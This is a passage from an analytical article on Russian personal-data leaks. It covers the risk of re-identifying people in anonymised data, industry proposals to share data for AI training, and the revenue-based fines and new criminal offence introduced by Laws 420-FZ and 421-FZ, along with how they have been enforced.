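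In Russia such databases are easy to find. Morosanova mentions a traffic police database on sale with more than 50 million records of cars and their owners, and argues that leaked tables make it fairly easy to identify people in anonymised data. Someone could do this with the leaked Yandex Food orders, which include phone numbers and coordinates. Given an "anonymous" set of phone locations, they could see where each phone is at night, look for an order delivered there, and often get a first name and phone number. In a large block of flats this would leave several candidates, but a second regular location, such as an office where the same person orders lunch, would narrow them down.

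Leaks and legal data sharing are therefore one problem, although the two camps mostly discuss them separately. An anonymisation method that was safe when a dataset was released can become unsafe after somebody else's leak, and the operator can't recall the data. Morosanova concludes that any test of anonymisation should account for leaked databases as well as public ones. Denuo describes the current standard as requiring that nobody can be identified without keys that the recipient does not have. A database that anyone can buy online is not a key in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether the standard covers it.

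The industry's answer is better technology. On 3 August 2026 the Big Data Association sent the digital ministry a letter asking it to let companies process personal data without consent if they use "privacy-enhancing technologies", according to Antipov, who cites Kommersant's account of the letter. These mathematical and software methods reduce the risk of exposing anyone when data is processed. For example, a company can add small random errors to its statistics, or two banks can compute a joint result without showing each other their customers. The association complains that the law treats such methods the same as weaker ones. Under its proposal, only Russian companies could process the data, only inside Russia and only for AI, and the risk of identification would have to be zero or no more than small fractions of a percent.

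That last condition is less strict than it sounds, since a risk of 0.1% per person in a database of 50 million would mean 50,000 identified people. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the association's claim that mature technologies, correctly applied, completely rule out identification. It matters more who would measure the risk and which leaked databases they would test against.

Aggregation is a stronger safeguard if the groups are large, but it can fail when they are small or when someone can compare two totals. If a clinic reports that 12 of its 300 employees have diabetes, and a month later that 11 of 299 do, anyone who knows who left has learned that person's diagnosis. Statistical offices have dealt with this for decades by hiding small groups and rounding numbers, which loses some detail. That loss hardly matters for planning roads and schools, but it matters a lot for a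 model that has to learn from individual histories, which is presumably why AI developers want more than totals.

A closed processing environment avoids some of that trade-off. The data stay on a controlled system, researchers run their calculations there, and only the results leave. The association's proposal for a "trusted intermediary" could work this way. A state-accredited organisation would store anonymised data and give AI developers access to it. Access would be free for data that the law requires and paid for commercial use. Matching the records against a leaked table would be much harder, but only if developers couldn't download them. The intermediary's staff would still have access to data from many companies in one place, and probiv sellers would pay well for it.

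## Fines tied to revenue: the demand, the law and its results

Ashmanov complains that nobody is held responsible for leaks, but he does not appear to have proposed a specific fine or prison term. The closest he comes to a remedy in his dated statements is his September 2020 call for a right to stop using digital technology, which would limit what companies collect.

In April 2022 the digital ministry proposed fining companies 1% of their annual revenue for a leak, according to Meduza. At the Human Rights Council's meeting with Putin that December, Kirill Kabanov also suggested revenue-based fines, alongside the proposal to criminalise the use of leaked data. Putin approved of both ideas. Meduza credits Kabanov and does not mention Ashmanov, so there is no good reason to credit Ashmanov with the instruction that followed.

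Two bills reached parliament at the end of 2023, and Putin signed both on 30 November 2024. Law 420-FZ raised the fines, and Law 421-FZ created a new crime. According to KKMP's summary, the notes attached to the bills put the number of leaked records at 197 million for January to August 2022 and at more than 1,130 million for the whole year. Both figures can be right only if far more records leaked in the last four months than in the first eight, or if the figures count different things. Later leak statistics are similarly hard to reconcile.

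### What a leak costs under Law 420-FZ

The new fines took effect on 30 May 2025. They apply when something an operator does, or fails to do, leads to an unlawful transfer of personal data. KKMP gives these amounts for companies:

| Leak | Fine in roubles |
|---|---|
| First leak, 1,000 to 10,000 people or 10,000 to 100,000 identifiers | 3–5 million |
| First leak, 10,000 to 100,000 people or 100,000 to 1 million identifiers | 5–10 million |
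| First leak, more than 100,000 people or 1 million identifiers | 10–15 million |
| First leak of special categories of data, such as health records | 10–15 million |
| First leak of biometric data | 15–20 million |
| Repeat leak of ordinary data | 1–3% of revenue, at least 20 million and at most 500 million |
| Repeat leak of special categories or biometric data | 1–3% of revenue, at least 25 million and at most 500 million |

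The fines for leaks of health and biometric data apply even if only one person is affected. Gemotest, which was fined 60,000 roubles for the leak of its patients' records, would now face a fine of at least 10 million. Yandex Food paid two fines in 2022, four months apart, for the leaks of its customer and courier databases. Today the second fine might well be a share of its revenue.

An "identifier" is a unique designation of information about a person in the operator's system. The definition is vague, but KKMP thinks it probably means each type of data held about someone. A customer list with names, phone numbers, email addresses and loyalty card numbers would then contain four identifiers per person. A shop that leaked 5,000 customers' records would fall in the lowest band if each record held four details, but in the next band if each held 30. Counting identifiers this way would give companies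 a reason to collect less data, and it is the part of the law closest to what Ashmanov asked for in 2020.

Published summaries of the repeat fine disagree. The consultancy Acsour, for example, gives a range of 0.1% to 3% of revenue with a minimum of 15 million roubles. It seems to have merged the normal fine with a reduced one. To get the reduction, a company must meet all of these conditions:

- it spent 0.1% of its annual revenue on information security in each of the previous three years, using a licensed contractor or its own licence;
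- it documented an audit of its data protection in the 12 months before the leak;
- there are no aggravating circumstances, such as ignoring an official demand to stop the violation.

The fine then falls to a tenth of the normal minimum, but never below 15 million or above 50 million roubles. For a repeat leak of ordinary data, this works out as follows for three imaginary companies:

| Annual revenue | 1–3% of revenue | Normal fine | Reduced fine |
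|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1–3 million | 20 million (20% of revenue) | 15 million |
| 10 billion | 100–300 million | 100–300 million (1–3%) | 15 million |
| 1 trillion | 10–30 billion | 500 million (0.05%) | 50 million |

The fine is therefore a percentage of revenue only for mid-sized companies. Below about 670 million roubles of revenue, even 3% is less than the 20 million minimum, so every company owes the same 20 million. If the court chooses 3%, the fine reaches the 500 million cap at about 16.7 billion roubles of revenue. At 1%, it reaches the cap at 50 billion, and beyond that it no longer rises with revenue. The largest operators, which hold the most data, face the smallest fines relative to their size.

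The reduction also helps small companies least. The company with 100 million roubles in revenue saves 5 million, a quarter of its fine, while the one with a trillion saves 450 million, or 90%. To qualify, the largest company must have spent 3 billion on security over three years, so the discount alone wouldn't justify the spending. The middle company would save much more than it spent, at least 85 million against 30 million. KKMP points out that nobody yet knows what counts as security spending, including whether staff training, new servers or a new entry pass system would qualify.

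People whose data leaked get no share of the fines. Lawmakers discussed a lower fine for companies that compensate their customers, but the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said no administrative offence has such a rule. A court may still take compensation into account under the general rules on mitigation.

### State bodies, officials and the new crime

State bodies can't face turnover-based fines, because for the new offences the law excludes state and municipal bodies and non-profit organisations from the definition of a legal entity. Their officials instead pay 200,000 to 600,000 roubles for a first leak of ordinary data, depending on its size, and 800,000 to 1.2 million for a repeat. These are large sums for a civil servant, and KKMP notes that the law doesn't specify whether the head of the body or the person in charge of security should pay. State-owned companies such as Sberbank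 are commercial companies, so turnover-based fines presumably apply to them.

This exemption is hard to defend, given how much of the data on sale comes from state systems. A body like the one behind Moscow Electronic School would pay no fine itself, however many children's records it lost. One argument for the exemption is that a fine on a ministry only moves public money from one account to another. Personal fines on officials avoid that problem but do little to fund better security.

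A new article of the Criminal Code, 272.1, came into force on 11 December 2024. It criminalises using, passing on, collecting or storing personal data obtained through unauthorised access "or other illegal methods", according to the President of Russia's *Criminal liability for the illegal use, transfer, collection, and storage* (2024). It also criminalises running a website or other service for storing or distributing such data. Penalties range from a fine of up to 300,000 roubles to ten years in prison, according to the lawyer Denis Lukash's *Новые штрафы и уголовные меры в области персональных данных* (2025).

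In an early case, investigators in Karelia, in north-western Russia, accused a department head at a state-founded company of passing details from the property register to acquaintances. The alleged conduct is probiv on a very small scale, and the case suggests that the article can be used against the insiders who supply the trade.

The article may also apply to people with better motives, such as journalists. Irina Levova, a director at the Big Data Association, describes it in her slides *Борьба с утечками* as liability for practically any action with leaked databases. Meduza and the broadcaster Current Time used the Yandex Food leak to identify the partner of Putin's daughter Maria Vorontsova, and Meduza used Gemotest's data to investigate a son of former president Dmitry Medvedev. Journalists in Russia who use leaked data this way now risk prosecution.

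### What business objected to

Companies and analysts warned for two years that turnover-based fines would be ruinous. At an open day on 14 August 2026, Milosh Vagner, the deputy head of Roskomnadzor, said that their warnings had proved to be conjecture because nobody had yet applied the turnover-based fine, Interfax reports. This is a weak reply, because the lack of fines so far doesn't show what will happen when a court imposes one.

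The objection looks exaggerated for large companies, since 500 million roubles is 0.05% of a trillion. It is much stronger for small ones, which could lose a fifth of their revenue or more. KKMP adds that sole traders face the same scale of fines as companies. It expects some with modest sales to build up more than 1,000 clients over several years, enough to risk a fine of 3–5 million roubles for a first leak.

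A more serious worry is that companies will conceal leaks. Operators must notify Roskomnadzor within 24 hours of discovering a leak, and those that don't report it risk a separate fine of 1–3 million roubles. Before the law took effect, Vagner urged companies to report past incidents by 30 May 2025, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor Urges Businesses to Report Data Leaks* (2025).

Suppose the fine for a large leak is 12 million roubles, and the fine for not reporting it is another 2 million. If reporting always leads to a fine, a company that reports the leak pays 12 million, while one that hides it pays 14 million only if the leak is discovered. Hiding the leak is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 86%. A company with billions in revenue has an even stronger incentive to hide a first leak, because admitting it exposes the company to a fine based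 on a percentage of its revenue for the next one.

Companies appear to have been reporting fewer of their breaches even before the new fines. Roskomnadzor received 200 breach notifications in 2024, 180 fewer than in 2023, according to www1.ru. Over the same period, the number of leaked databases rose sharply. Some of those databases may have been old or fake, but it is hard to explain why notifications fell by nearly half if companies were reporting honestly.

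Stolen databases often surface even when the company stays silent. *РКН: Общая сумма штрафов за утечки данных за полтора года — 2,6 млн руб.* (2026), in the magazine Open Systems, reports that Roskomnadzor carried out its five unscheduled inspections where a database was compromised but the operator did not confirm a leak. KKMP also interprets failure to notify as an aggravating circumstance for a repeat leak, which would make the company lose its discount. These rules make silence riskier, though five inspections in more than a year and a half won't deter many companies. A larger discount for prompt reporting would probably do more to encourage disclosure.

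Finally, companies object that the law punishes the victims of hackers. Andrei Likhachev, the head of a legal firm, gives the usual answer in *Почему важно сообщать об утечке персональных данных* (2026) that being a victim does not remove the company's liability, but this oversimplifies the law. Under the Code of Administrative Offences, a company is guilty only if it could have followed the rules and did not take every measure available. A company that took all reasonable precautions and was still breached by a skilled attacker should have a defence. But KKMP warns that "every measure" is very broad, and after a successful attack it is nearly always possible to name something else the company could have done.

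Some liability for hacked companies is fair, because they chose to hold the data and their customers had no say in how they protected it. But the fault test needs clearer standards. Without them, careful companies can't tell whether their security spending will protect them from a fine.

### Do banks really leak so little?

Outside evidence supports Sberbank's claim that credit institutions leak little, but doesn't confirm its figure of at most 2%. According to www1.ru, Roskomnadzor found that trade and services companies leaked most often in 2024, and that insurance, medicine, trade and education led in 2023. Retail and medicine are also the sectors Sberbank blamed.

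Kasperskaya's company InfoWatch found that most Russian fines for leaks in the first half of 2026 were imposed on IT and security firms, industry and trade. But *Оборотные штрафы за утечки персональных данных – вопрос времени* (2026), in Open Systems, reports that finance was among the three sectors that paid fines most often worldwide. Russian banks may be better protected than banks elsewhere, or Russian regulators may pursue them less.

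Even if Sberbank's 2% figure is accurate, it measures only how often banks appear among the sources of leaked data. One database the size of the one attributed to Alfa-Bank matters more than dozens from small online shops. Bank employees who sell individual lookups also leave no database to count, so banks could still be a major source for probiv.

### Have courts used the fines?

No court had imposed a turnover-based fine by late August 2026. Vagner said on 14 August that Roskomnadzor had recorded no repeat leak since the start of 2025 and had opened no case under the main provision on repeat leaks. Market participants told Kommersant that companies had bigger security budgets and had adapted to the law. Three days later Vedomosti gave a different explanation, that the mechanism for repeat violations had not yet had time to work.

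The better explanation is probably the legal definition of a repeat offence. Under the code's general rule, a company counts as already punished from the day a penalty takes legal force until a year after it has paid. If the leak provisions use "repeat" in that sense, a turnover-based fine requires a first penalty and then another leak within that period. A company that loses five databases before any court rules on the first would not be a repeat offender.

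Very few companies can have received that first penalty under the new rules. InfoWatch found only one case in which a court applied them between January 2025 and June 2026. Vagner put the total of all leak fines since the start of 2025 at 2.6 million roubles, less than the minimum for a single company that leaks the data of 1,000 people. Most of the fines probably concerned leaks from before 30 May 2025, when the old amounts applied, and courts can reduce fines for small businesses.

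Enforcement has not increased since before the law. In 2022 officials drew up 66 offence reports over leaks, and fines came to just over 2 million roubles, according to Roskomnadzor's report for that year. The 40 reports and 2.6 million roubles since January 2025 cover more than 19 months, so both the number of cases and the total fined per year have fallen. InfoWatch's total is a little higher but still small, with roughly 1.5 million roubles in fines in all of 2025 and 13 fines worth 2.2 million in the first half of 2026.

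Vagner presented the small numbers as a sign that the law motivates companies without punishing many of them, and said that Roskomnadzor has no targets for fines. The threat of a large fine can change behaviour before any company has to pay one. But Kommersant also reports that officials found violations in the handling of user data in 135,000 of the 159,000 cases they checked. Most were presumably paperwork failures on websites rather than leaks, but they don't suggest that companies have become careful.

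InfoWatch expects more fines under the new rules from 2027 and says turnover-based fines are only a matter of time. It benefits if companies believe this, but the forecast is reasonable, since a company has to be penalised once before it can face a repeat penalty. Even then, Russia's maximum fine will be modest by foreign standards. The South Korean online marketplace Coupang was fined $409 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 70 times the Russian cap at the August exchange rate.

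### Have leaks fallen?

Officials have claimed that leaks fell thirteen-fold in 2025, which Carnegie disputes. Roskomnadzor counted 135 leaks with more than 710 million records in 2024. If the claim refers to records, it would mean about 55 million leaked in 2025. CNews's figures imply about 535 million rows in new open databases in 2025, which would be only a quarter below Roskomnadzor's 2024 total.

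The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Roskomnadzor counts the leaks it has recorded as a regulator. It recorded 135 in 2024, less than a quarter of the 592 databases in the count Kolomychenko cites. CNews's figures cover only new databases in open access. Rostelecom's count for 2026 consists mostly of repackaged old data, so it is a better guide to how much data is circulating than to how much companies have recently lost.

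The counts are of records, usually rows in a table, so they don't show how many people were affected. A regular customer of a delivery service may appear in hundreds of records. The 710 million records for 2024 come to almost five for every person in Russia.

The number of newly published databases seems to have dropped. The multiple reported by CNews implies about 216 in 2025, down from 592 in 2024, and 54 appeared in the first half of 2026. The drop fits the timing of the law, which Putin signed at the end of 2024. Companies had six months to prepare before the fines took effect, and some appear to have spent more on security.

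But CNews also reports that adverts selling or distributing data rose by almost 60% while the number of new open databases fell. Attackers have increasingly targeted companies' whole IT systems instead of single websites, and those who get in may prefer to sell the data or demand a ransom instead of publishing it. The fall in open databases is therefore good evidence that less data is being published, but much weaker evidence that less is being stolen. The fines may have contributed to the fall, but so few have been imposed so far that any effect must have come from the fear of them.
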